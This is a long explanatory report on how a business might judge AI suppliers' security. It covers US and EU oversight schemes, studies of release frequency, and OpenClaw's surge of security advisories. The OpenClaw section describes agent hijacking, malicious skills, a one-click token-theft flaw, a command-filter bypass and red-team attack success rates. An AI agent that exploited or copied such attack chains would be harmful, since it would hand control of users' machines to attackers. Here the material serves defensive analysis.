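On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tests measure the models' offensive capabilities. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the framework private, although it is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin,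 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

The scope has been unsettled from the start. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the White House's 4 August meeting with more than ten companies, says officials told them that open-weight models would be exempt for now. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to include open models once they reached frontier level. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never designed for Chinese laboratories.

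The retailer can learn almost nothing from this framework. Its main model is open-weight and probably far too weak to qualify. If the translation provider announced that its model had "passed government review", the retailer could not find out what the test was, how the model scored, or whether the review covered the provider's servers.

### The dispute over the testing centre

The retailer could at least read the testing centre's reports on hijacking, but the centre has stopped publishing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and formally remains part of the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes a small body under strain. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few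 months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

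Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could be right. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the reports remain secret. Publishing the reports regularly, with methods and raw results, would answer much of the criticism whichever office the staff report to.

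The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure premises and government contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers.

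### FedRAMP

The federation compares its proposal to FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services before US agencies use them. Under FedRAMP, an assessor examines the service and the government makes the final decision. Unlike the testing framework, FedRAMP covers the platform's own defences, including who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and monitors its systems, and how quickly it repairs flaws.

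FedRAMP's traditional procedure could take a year or more and produced hundreds of pages of description. In 2025 FedRAMP began a faster route, 20x, which replaces much of that writing with evidence that software can collect and check automatically. That August, it started giving priority on this route to conversational AI services meant for everyday use by federal staff. Applicants had to offer business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and to keep agencies' data separate.

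A faster review of this kind need not be weaker. A program that checks daily whether each database requires a password would have been more likely to catch DeepSeek's mistake than an auditor who read a description of the company's policies once a year. But automatic checks cover only the systems the provider connects to them, and DeepSeek's open database might have been one nobody had listed.

Private companies can consult FedRAMP's public list of approved services for free. The retailer should confirm that the entry matches the product it is buying, because some providers run a separate government edition with stricter settings. Approval concerns cloud security, so a service can qualify even if its model is easy to hijack.

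### Duties in the European Union

European law places duties on the makers of some AI systems, but many of these duties do not apply yet. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. It lists several AI-specific threats, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit.

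The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. A customer-support agent that pays small refunds is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not protect the retailer even after those dates.

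The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This requirement is closer to what a buyer of hosted AI wants, but the buyer does not receive the results of any inspection.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which also requires package lists, covers products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main duties, including secure design and security updates, start in December 2027. The law also covers a manufacturer's remote servers if the product cannot work without them. It could therefore cover a phone chat app and its servers, but probably not a translation service that customers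 reach only over the internet.

The older data-protection law, the GDPR, fills some of that gap. It requires appropriate security for personal data whatever technology a company uses, and in most cases the company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach. This is the most relevant duty for an open database full of European users' chats, although it usually takes effect after the damage is done.

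| Official check | Question it addresses | Can a buyer see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| US framework under Order 14409 | Can the model help people attack others? | No |
| CAISSI's hijacking tests | Can an outsider turn the agent against its user? | Only for models in its published reports |
| FedRAMP | Does the provider protect its cloud service? | Approval status, on a public list |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Does a high-risk AI system resist attack? | Not yet in force |
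| Cyber Resilience Act | Does the maker design and maintain its product securely? | Mostly from December 2027 |

### Whether checks should be mandatory

Buyers cannot inspect a provider's servers, and most are too small to demand access. When a provider is careless, much of the harm falls on people who never chose that provider, such as a retailer's customers. These are the usual grounds for compulsory safety rules. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find a problem. Gao reports that Anthropic favours mandatory tests and independent assessment, and would let the government block a high-risk release.

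Opponents worry that a government could misuse such a power. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including on what a model may output. Secret or complicated rules can also favour large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that developers of open-source AI were largely left out of the preview of the American framework. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers.

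Both sides can cite the events of June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then limited its next release at the government's request. Just Security had argued that the president could not impose a permit system without a supporting law, but export controls apparently gave him much of the same power. The Center, whose article is by the same Adam Conner, still wants the government involved, but under a law passed by Congress that provides for public disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press proposes a fixed time limit on each review, after which the company may release the model by default.

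Most of these objections are to letting officials decide whether a model may be released. They carry less weight against a duty to secure the servers, because an inspector who checks for databases without passwords has no say over what the model tells its users. Such a duty would also address the retailer's problem more directly. A mandatory 30-day review of R1's hacking ability would not have secured the DeepSeek database that Wiz found exposed.

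A sensible minimum would require providers of widely used services to scan all their exposed systems continuously, have an independent assessor test them, and report serious incidents publicly. The rules could exempt small providers that handle no sensitive data, since a fixed audit fee burdens them most. Inspectors could still reduce the requirements to paperwork, and neither side has offered figures on how much compulsory checks reduce breaches. Until such a rule exists, the retailer can write the same three requirements into its contract with the translation provider and send the provider as little personal data as the job allows.

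## Whether frequent releases make ordinary software less secure

A retailer comparing AI suppliers will find that some release a new version every week and others twice a year. Research on ordinary software mostly doesn't support treating weekly releases as a sign of carelessness. But people use "fast" to mean three different things, and the research covers only one of them well.

Time to first launch is how long a team works on a product before the public can use it. Release frequency is how often the team publishes new versions afterwards, and user growth is how quickly people adopt the product. Fast growth, as with DeepSeek's chat app, adds no flaws to the code but puts more people at risk from each one.

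Releasing more often does not necessarily add flaws. A team that writes 100,000 lines of code a year and tests every line equally well will introduce about as many flaws whether it releases once a year or every six weeks. With six-week releases, however, a finished fix waits an average of three weeks for the next version instead of six months. Frequent releases become a problem if the team tests less to keep up.

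The main studies, on the Firefox browser and Java packages, measure release frequency. Other research covers deadline pressure and skipped reviews, which are closer to what happens in a rushed launch. None of these studies measures time to first launch or user growth.

### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Mozilla used to release a major version of Firefox about once a year. In 2011 it switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome. The change created a natural experiment, because the product and most of its developers stayed the same. From January 2012 Mozilla also offered an extended-support version, which organisations could keep for about a year while receiving little except security fixes. Researchers could therefore compare Firefox before and after the switch, and the fast and slow versions over the same period.

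*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared Firefox's rapid versions 10 to 20 with the extended-support versions available at the same time. Each rapid version added an average of 290,000 lines of code, while each extended-support update added about 4,700. Yet the rapid versions had 465 disclosed vulnerabilities and the extended-support versions had 420, all of which also affected the rapid versions.

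The similarity is less surprising given that Mozilla made its extended-support versions by copying rapid versions 10 and 17, which contained code from earlier rapid releases. The comparison therefore shows how many known vulnerabilities came with the changes made after each copy, but it can't show whether Firefox would have been safer if Mozilla had never switched to rapid releases.

The comparison over time is less favourable to rapid releases. Disclosures averaged 22 per six weeks in the two years before the switch and 30 afterwards, a rise of 36%. Clark and colleagues do not consider this substantial, because the count ranged from zero to more than 70 per period, and most flaws were in older code. More people may also have been looking for flaws after the switch.

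Mozilla's new schedule had a release every six weeks, but new code first spent six weeks in development, six being stabilised and six in public beta testing. In *Rapid releases and security* (2011), Jesse Ruderman of Mozilla wrote that the schedule had reduced the pressure to rush half-finished features, since a feature that missed one release could go into the next. The security team could hold a feature back with less argument, and its reviews no longer piled up before one annual deadline. He also described the risk that attackers could study security fixes before most users received them, because Mozilla put the fixes in its public source code for volunteers to test.

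Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, studied bugs and crashes rather than vulnerabilities. They compared Firefox 3.6 and 4, which were released on the older schedule, with versions 5 to 9.

| Measure | Result under six-week releases |
|---|---|
| Bugs reported after release, per day | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference |
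| Running time before a crash | Significantly shorter |
| Median time to fix a bug | 6 days, down from 16 |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Smaller |
| Time until half of crash reports came from the new version | About 4 weeks for Firefox 7, compared with 9 for Firefox 4 |

The faster fixes and faster adoption are the results most relevant to security, because a fix protects only the people who install it. But the study covers only bugs found through users' crash reports, and many security flaws never cause a crash. The improvement in repair time may also be exaggerated, because bugs in recent versions that would take months to fix could not yet count as fixed. Firefox 9, for example, came out on 20 December 2011, a day before the study period ended.

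Almost 20% of users stayed on an outdated version for a long time under the new schedule. Many of them were companies that had too little time to test each new release. Mozilla introduced the extended-support version for these users.

### Whether attackers need time to learn new code

Clark and colleagues suggest that Firefox's frequent changes partly protected it. People who search for vulnerabilities must first learn how the code works. If Mozilla replaces part of it every six weeks, some of that knowledge becomes useless, and some flaws disappear before anybody finds them. An earlier paper, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), called the quiet period after a release the "honeymoon effect".

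Of the 617 vulnerabilities disclosed after the switch to rapid releases, 16% originated in code written since then. Only 41.5% of those came to light while the version that introduced them was still current, so the share of all vulnerabilities that people found in brand-new code was

0.16 × 0.415 ≈ 0.066, or about 7%.

This supports a learning period less strongly than it may seem to. About 10% of the code changed with each release, including deletions, so the newest code made up less than 10% of the browser. If flaws were equally common and equally easy to find everywhere, a share of about 7% would be unsurprising. The researchers also report an average of about 3% across versions, which fits their explanation better. Attackers may well need time to learn new code, but the Firefox figures do not establish how much protection this gives.

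The study also relied on disclosure dates, but an attacker who finds a flaw may use it for months without telling anyone. Version 19 introduced 35 of the known vulnerabilities. Its users had these flaws from the first day, and 70% of the flaws remained undisclosed until version 21, 12 weeks later.

Security specialists have long warned against relying on attackers' ignorance. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but warn that relying on this is risky and can create a false sense of security. New code gives defenders a similar but temporary advantage, because attackers need time to learn it. A new AI platform may benefit less, because much of it may consist of existing packages that attackers already know. AI tools that read code quickly could further shorten the time attackers need.

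### Frequent releases among Java packages

In *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks*, Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) looked at far more software. They examined all 203,861 releases of 10,000 packages chosen at random from Maven Central, a large registry for Java. For each release, they counted the known vulnerabilities in the other packages it used directly.

Packages with fewer than two releases a year had an average of about 20 known vulnerabilities per release in their dependencies. Packages with more than ten releases a year had fewer than five. The correlation between release frequency and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.50, on a scale where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives 0.25, so release frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation between packages. (The method averages over each release's dependencies,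 so the figures of 20 and five are not totals.)

The study counted known vulnerabilities in the packages' dependencies, not flaws in the packages' own code. Suppose two packages use the same logging library. One was last released in 2019, with a version of the library in which researchers have since found six vulnerabilities. The other was released last month with the current version, which has no known vulnerabilities. The first package scores six and the second scores zero, even if the first package's own code is better. The result therefore largely measures how out of date the dependencies are. Packages with more than ten releases a year typically had dependencies less than 500 days out of date, compared with more than 1,500 days for those with fewer than five.

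Frequent releases may not be the reason for the fresher dependencies. A well-funded project can pay people to publish new versions and to watch for security advisories, while an abandoned hobby project does neither. Shafin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine differences in resources and policies. If the hobby project began releasing every month without updating its dependencies, its users would be no safer.

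In their companion study, *Chasing the Clock*, Rabbi, Champa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure repair time. They found that among 1,411 Maven packages with known vulnerabilities, those with more frequent releases had somewhat shorter repair times, though the rank correlation was weak (−0.25). Critical vulnerabilities took an average of 1,433 days to fix, and low-severity ones took 1,662.

Rabbi and colleagues measured repair time from the release of the first affected version, which may have been years before anyone noticed the flaw, so those averages of about four years do not mean that developers ignored reports for that long. The measure also favours packages with frequent releases almost automatically. A package released once a year cannot have a repair time much below a year, even if its developers write the fix in an hour.

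A better starting point is the day a fix becomes available. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) measured from that day for 458 vulnerabilities on npm, the JavaScript registry, and about 201,000 packages that depended on the affected code. These packages took more than six months on average to start using the fixed version. A package's release frequency, age and rules for accepting updates helped predict whether it would respond quickly. Packages that automatically accepted only the smallest category of update missed about 30% of fixes on average. The study still can't show that publishing more often causes a quicker response, but it does measure how long packages take to adopt a fix, which a buyer needs to know.

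All these studies count known vulnerabilities, and the number known depends partly on how hard people look. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared vulnerability reports for npm and PyPI packages with automated scores for security practices such as code review. Packages with better scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The likelier reason is that well-run projects attract more scrutiny and publish what they find, not that good practices create flaws. The individual practices explained only 9–12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, so neither a high score nor a short list of advisories is strong evidence that a package has few flaws.

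### Deadlines, skipped tests and skipped review

How often a team releases software does not determine whether it is rushed, so research on time pressure is more relevant to hurried launches. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on the subject. Among the studies that measured outcomes, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite. Chance could easily explain two of those three results, and the third was a simple correlation.

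The effect of time pressure on defects varies between studies. In one group of distributed projects, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least, with pressure measured by how many tasks the team was doing at once. Staff at a telecommunications company named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects. A study of projects with rushed schedules at another company found no increase in defects. These papers mostly concern defects in general, and only some defects are vulnerabilities.

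It is fairly clear how time pressure harms software quality. Developers write less documentation and skip tests and code reviews. In one survey of software reviews, 75% of respondents named time pressure as an obstacle. Another survey covered eight failed projects, and in six of them over-ambitious delivery dates had led teams to omit quality checks. Kuutila and colleagues also describe a study in which testing became more deadline-driven after a move to rapid releases, so Ruderman's account of reduced pressure at Mozilla may not apply everywhere.

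In one experiment, testers with a short deadline each found fewer defects than testers with more time, but they found more per hour. A team that combined the results of several hurried testers could find 71% more defects for the same total effort. If the retailer has four hours to review its refund tool, it may do better to have two people work separately for two hours each.

Firefox also provides evidence on skipped testing. Mozilla can move an urgent change directly into a later stage of testing or into the public version, which removes six weeks of testing for each stage skipped. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) found that about 8–9% of these accelerated changes introduced new faults. Some were security fixes, and Mozilla's release managers thought urgency might have lowered their quality. The paper does not give the rate for changes that went through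 every stage, so it cannot show how much skipping stages added to the risk. Among changes that went straight to the public version, those that caused faults were larger, with a median of 108 lines compared with 27 for the rest.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on security. Thompson studied 2,881 GitHub projects and counted the changes that developers had merged themselves without anyone else commenting. He used a machine-learning model to estimate how many of each project's reported problems concerned security. After adjusting for differences such as project size, age and popularity, he found that ten additional unreviewed changes were associated with 1.7% more security problems. In his model, each additional unreviewed change multiplies the expected number of security problems by 1.0017, so 100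 more would be associated with an increase of about 18.5% (1.0017^100 ≈ 1.185).

This is a correlation, and careful teams may differ from careless ones in other ways. Thompson therefore also compared projects that adopted code review partway through their development with other projects. Review appeared to reduce security problems in projects that already had many of them. But the total number of reported problems may have risen, perhaps because the new process encouraged people to report more. He found no link between the amount of discussion during review and the number of security problems. He did not record why developers skipped reviews, so a deadline was only one possible reason.

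### What applies to AI platforms

The retailer should check whether an inference server's releases contain prompt security fixes, rather than reject it for releasing frequently. For each important package, the retailer can look up the last few advisories that affected its dependencies and count the days until the package adopted the fixed versions. A delay that is usually a few days is better evidence of good security than the number of releases a year.

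Frequent releases also create work for the buyer. If all 32 packages behind the server published a new version every six weeks, the retailer would receive about 277 updates a year, or more than five a week. It could not review each one thoroughly, even with a three-day waiting period. An extended-support version with prompt security fixes would reduce that work. The Firefox comparison suggests that such a version would not necessarily have many more known vulnerabilities than the frequently updated one.

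These findings are much weaker evidence about an AI platform that launches before anyone has reviewed it. Firefox was seven years old when Mozilla changed its release schedule. Mozilla had a security team, paid outsiders for reports of flaws and tested each change for months. A new platform may have none of these safeguards, and its first version consists entirely of new code and untested combinations of old code. The studies also cover browsers and software packages, whose flaws developers can usually correct with a patch. Fixing an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email may instead require a different model or tighter limits on its tools.

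A supplier that justifies an early launch by promising quick fixes can limit how long attackers have to use a vulnerability, but it cannot recover customer records they have already copied. Before connecting such a product to real orders, the retailer should ask who reviewed the first version, what they tested and which problems were still unfixed at launch. It should ask the same questions of a supplier that spent two years on its product, since a long development period does not guarantee a security review.

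## What OpenClaw's fast launch shows

OpenClaw is an AI agent with a marketplace, ClawHub, that attackers filled with malicious skills. The agent became hugely popular before many people had examined its code, and its maintainers then published 602 security advisories in three and a half months. The advisories describe many real flaws, but their number also depends on how many people were looking for flaws, which tools they used and what the maintainers chose to publish.

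### From weekend project to first advisories

According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. It was a weekend project that let him control his computer through WhatsApp messages. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it quickly became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. On 29 January, when he announced the project's present name, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in one week. The new release included 34 security-related changes, and he wrote that the project had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone". The first security advisories followed two days later.

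GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars by 26 August. Neither OpenClaw nor GitHub seems to have published an installation count. *Agents Unleashed* mentions "millions of installations" within a few days but gives no source. With 2 million visitors, that would mean about one installation per visitor. Li and colleagues give a second-hand figure of more than 3 million monthly users in late April.

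### Two counts of the advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 advisories "filed" between 31 January and 15 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GitHub's records to count 602 published by 15 May.

The word "filed" could refer to every report that researchers sent in, which would be a much larger number. By OpenClaw's own figures, researchers had submitted 1,309 reports by 30 April, of which the project had published 535. But 470 fits the published series. According to *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, a summary of a talk by Steinberger, the project had published 469 advisories when the number of reports stood at 1,142. The two studies therefore appear to count the same thing, and their average rates are comparable:

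- 470 ÷ 75 days ≈ 6.3 a day to 15 April.
- 602 ÷ 105 days ≈ 5.7 a day to 15 May.

The longer period includes the shorter one, so these averages hide some of the change. Separate periods show it better:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Advisories published | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |
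| 16 April to 15 May | 30 | 132 | 4.4 |

The rate fell sharply after February, but in the last period it was still about as high as in the first. These are publication dates, so the February peak may partly reflect maintainers working through a backlog.

Counts of CVE numbers give different results again. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) found 255 advisories on the project's page on 10 March. The security company VulnCheck had listed 170 without CVE numbers. Many companies' security tools look only for CVE numbers and could have missed those 170. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a hostile blog post, later counted 433 CVE records, or about 2.6 a day. That rate is calculated from the first release in November, so it includes more than two months in which the project published no advisories.

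### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the program they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the chat apps, the agent and the program that runs commands | 121 |
| Channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms, such as Telegram and Slack | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which system commands the agent may run | 77 |
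| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into actions on files and web pages | 69 |
| Container | Isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the machine | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Load code and instructions from other people | 28 |
| Model's input | Collects the text that the model reads | 11 |
| Other parts | Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 |

In their analysis, the common design fault is that each part of the program had its own rules for whom and what to trust. No single set of rules covered the whole path from an incoming message to a command on the user's machine.

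For example, in OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, an owner could allow messages only from "alice", meaning the account with that permanent ID. But OpenClaw also accepted anyone whose display name was "alice", and users can freely change their display names. Developers made the same kind of mistake in the connections to Telegram, Discord and several other platforms, which led to 13 advisories. The researchers argue that one shared function for checking identities would have prevented all 13.

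The command policy had a similar weakness because it compared the text of commands without accounting for how the computer would interpret them. It blocked a risky option of the `sort` program, `--compress-program`, but allowed the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, which `sort` treats as the same option.

Small flaws in different parts could also combine into a serious attack. In one sequence, an attacker could get the agent to connect to an outside address and send its login token there. The attacker could then use the token to change the list of approved commands so that the agent would run the attacker's program. The maintainers fixed each step separately, but Suwansathit and colleagues think such combinations will recur until a single check covers the whole sequence.

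Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 advisories. The maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of these critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, so about a third were high or critical. The most common type, with 77 cases, was a faulty check on what a user is allowed to do. Most of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes that developers could patch, but the agent's access to files and passwords made them more dangerous than usual.

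Some security failures, such as misconfigured installations and unexpected behaviour by the agent, may never lead to an advisory. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) covers both in its study of security problems that users described on Reddit and GitHub.

### A one-click attack

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, affected versions before 2026.1.29. OpenClaw's control page could read a gateway address from the link that opened it, then connect to that address without asking the user and send it the user's login token (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*).

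An attacker only had to put the address of their own server in a link and persuade the user to click it. The control page then connected to that server and sent it the user's token, which let the attacker take control of the agent and run programs on the user's machine. Because the connection was outgoing, a firewall that blocked only incoming connections would not have stopped it.

### How many installations were exposed

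OpenClaw's gateway was supposed to be reachable only from the user's own machine, which Li and colleagues describe as the default. Many installations were exposed to the open internet anyway, because of Docker settings, installation on a rented cloud server, or the owner's choice.

Other defaults made this mistake more dangerous. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports that access was open by default until January 2026, when the project began requiring approval for new contacts. OpenClaw also stored passwords and keys as plain text and ran with all the permissions of the user's account. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August, but it was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a Register article. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained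 when the project tightened restrictions.

Published counts of exposed installations range from hundreds to more than 500,000, mainly because they measure different things.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | More than 42,000 | Installations reachable from the internet |
| Mid-February | 93% of those, or about 39,000 | Vulnerable because of default settings |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | Installations reachable from the internet |
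| Late March | More than 30,000 | Reachable, with serious security risks |
| Late March | More than 15,000 | Open to a known attack that runs the attacker's code |
| March | Hundreds | Control pages that revealed keys and other settings |

The February figures come from Fort and the first three March figures from Li and colleagues, and both sources report numbers from other people's scans. The last figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who cite the security journalist Brian Krebs.

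A reachable installation responds when somebody connects to it, but it may require a password and be fully patched. It is exploitable only if it has a weakness that an attacker can use. By the March figures, about 3% of reachable installations (15,000 of 500,000) were open to a known attack that could run code. The February figure of 93% covers weak settings, so it includes fully patched machines. That 93% amounts to about 39,000 installations, which is fairly close to the 30,000 with serious risks in March.

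The twelvefold rise in reachable installations is harder to explain, because GitHub stars rose by only about two thirds in the same period, from 200,000 to 335,000. Use may have grown faster than stars, especially during a surge in China in March, but the later scan probably also used a broader definition. None of these figures counts machines that attackers broke into.

If the retailer tries this kind of agent, it should test whether the gateway can be reached from an outside network. It should also turn on the sandbox itself.

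### Four explanations for the high count

By 26 August, OpenClaw had more than 80,000 commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub, or about 290 a day since its first release. Even with an ordinary number of mistakes per line, so much new code would contain many flaws.

Some of the advisories also suggest haste. OpenClaw originally passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so a bad setting could give the agent control of the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, which Suwansathit and colleagues consider typical of a feature that developers built first and secured later. Steinberger accepts that there were real bugs, including faulty logins and ways out of the sandbox.

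If the team had delayed the launch by a month just to run standard code scanners, it would probably still have missed most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the vulnerable code from 217 advisories. Together, the scanners raised a warning in the right file for only 68 (31%). The team would have needed people, or better tools, to look for mistakes specific to agents.

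GitHub's records of reports to OpenClaw begin on 10 January, 47 days after the first release. The code was public during that time, but few people knew about it. The first wave of advisories came immediately after the surge in popularity, which is strong evidence that having more people looking at the code increased the number of advisories. The evidence is not conclusive, because the program was also growing and some of the flaws were new.

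Researchers also had personal reasons to choose OpenClaw. Steinberger calls every CVE against it "a career trophy". Vincent Koc, now the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention after Steinberger had ignored him. An account in Koc's name reported nine of the first 73 published flaws, more than any other individual in Fort's ranking.

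OpenClaw's reporting process is relatively open. GitHub lets a researcher report a flaw privately and the maintainer publish it without outside approval, while a company with closed code can fix a similar flaw without telling anyone. skills.sh's *Security Triage*, a set of instructions for OpenClaw's maintainers, also tells them to keep a report open if the latest release is still affected, even if the source code has already been fixed. A project with looser rules would publish fewer advisories for the same flaws.

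The project's rules also reduce the count. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so the maintainers reject reports that depend on several people sharing an agent. By 30 April they had closed 746 of the 1,309 reports (57%) as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that researchers had labelled critical. Many were probably worthless, and Steinberger gives the example of a report that an agent able to run commands can run commands. But a project has an interest in defining vulnerabilities narrowly, and no outsider seems to have checked a sample of the rejected reports.

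**AI tools can find flaws faster.** Fort is a co-founder of the security company AISLE, whose AI system found 15 of the first 73 published flaws (21%). Of those 15, one was rated critical and nine high. These are the company's own figures, but anyone can check the credits on the published advisories. The same system found 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts had reviewed for decades, so AI tools can also raise the count for old, carefully developed software. They also help people write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. These add to the reports a project receives, but not to its published advisories if the maintainers reject them.

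All four explanations are probably partly right. The repeated design mistakes show that the code had many real flaws, and the timing shows that attention led people to find them. Nobody can yet say how much each explanation accounts for, because the surge in January brought new users, contributors, researchers and AI tools almost at once.

### The rise in vulnerabilities across all software

The number of recorded vulnerabilities also rose sharply in software unrelated to OpenClaw. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. OpenClaw's 433 CVE records would be less than half a per cent of the 2026 total.

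Suppose two agents each launch with 200 flaws, one in 2024 and the other in 2026. In each agent's first six months, researchers find 10% of the older agent's flaws and, with help from AI tools, 60% of the newer agent's (these percentages are invented). The older agent then has 20 advisories and the newer one has 120, although both launched with the same number of flaws. The newer agent could even be safer by then, because its developers have had the chance to fix 100 more flaws.

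Better detection does not make the increase harmless, because the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit roughly doubled too. According to Clubic, the exploited share of recorded vulnerabilities stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

The exploited count also has limits. A member of VulnCheck's team told Open Source Security (2026) that the company collects reports of exploitation from many sources, including software makers, security firms and its own decoy machines. A flaw that a government used once counts the same as one that criminals used on thousands of computers. More monitoring can also raise the count by revealing attacks that nobody would have noticed before.

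### The missing comparison

To find out whether OpenClaw's fast launch made it less secure, researchers would need to compare it with agent products that launched more slowly and allow for differences in code size, users, scrutiny and the severity of flaws. No published study appears to do this.

Steinberger compared OpenClaw with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, OpenClaw had 16.6 advisories a day and the kernel had eight or nine. But OpenClaw's figure includes reports that it rejected. It published about six a day, fewer than the kernel, but this isn't evidence that OpenClaw is more secure, because the kernel has a different purpose, a much longer history and its own rules for what to publish.

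Li and colleagues compare and classify the designs of eight agent platforms but do not measure how often each has flaws. Zhang and colleagues study only OpenClaw's code and leave other agents to future work.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They ran 205 test attacks on OpenClaw and five products related to it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. With the same underlying model, Kimi K2.5, the attacks had very different results:

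| Type of attack | Success on OpenClaw | Success on KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading to other machines | 8.33% | 66.67% |
| Fetching and preparing attack tools | 14.29% | 57.14% |

The model was the same, so the software around it probably made much of the difference. But the samples are small. The figures in the first row are consistent with one success in 12 tests for OpenClaw and eight in 12 for KimiClaw.

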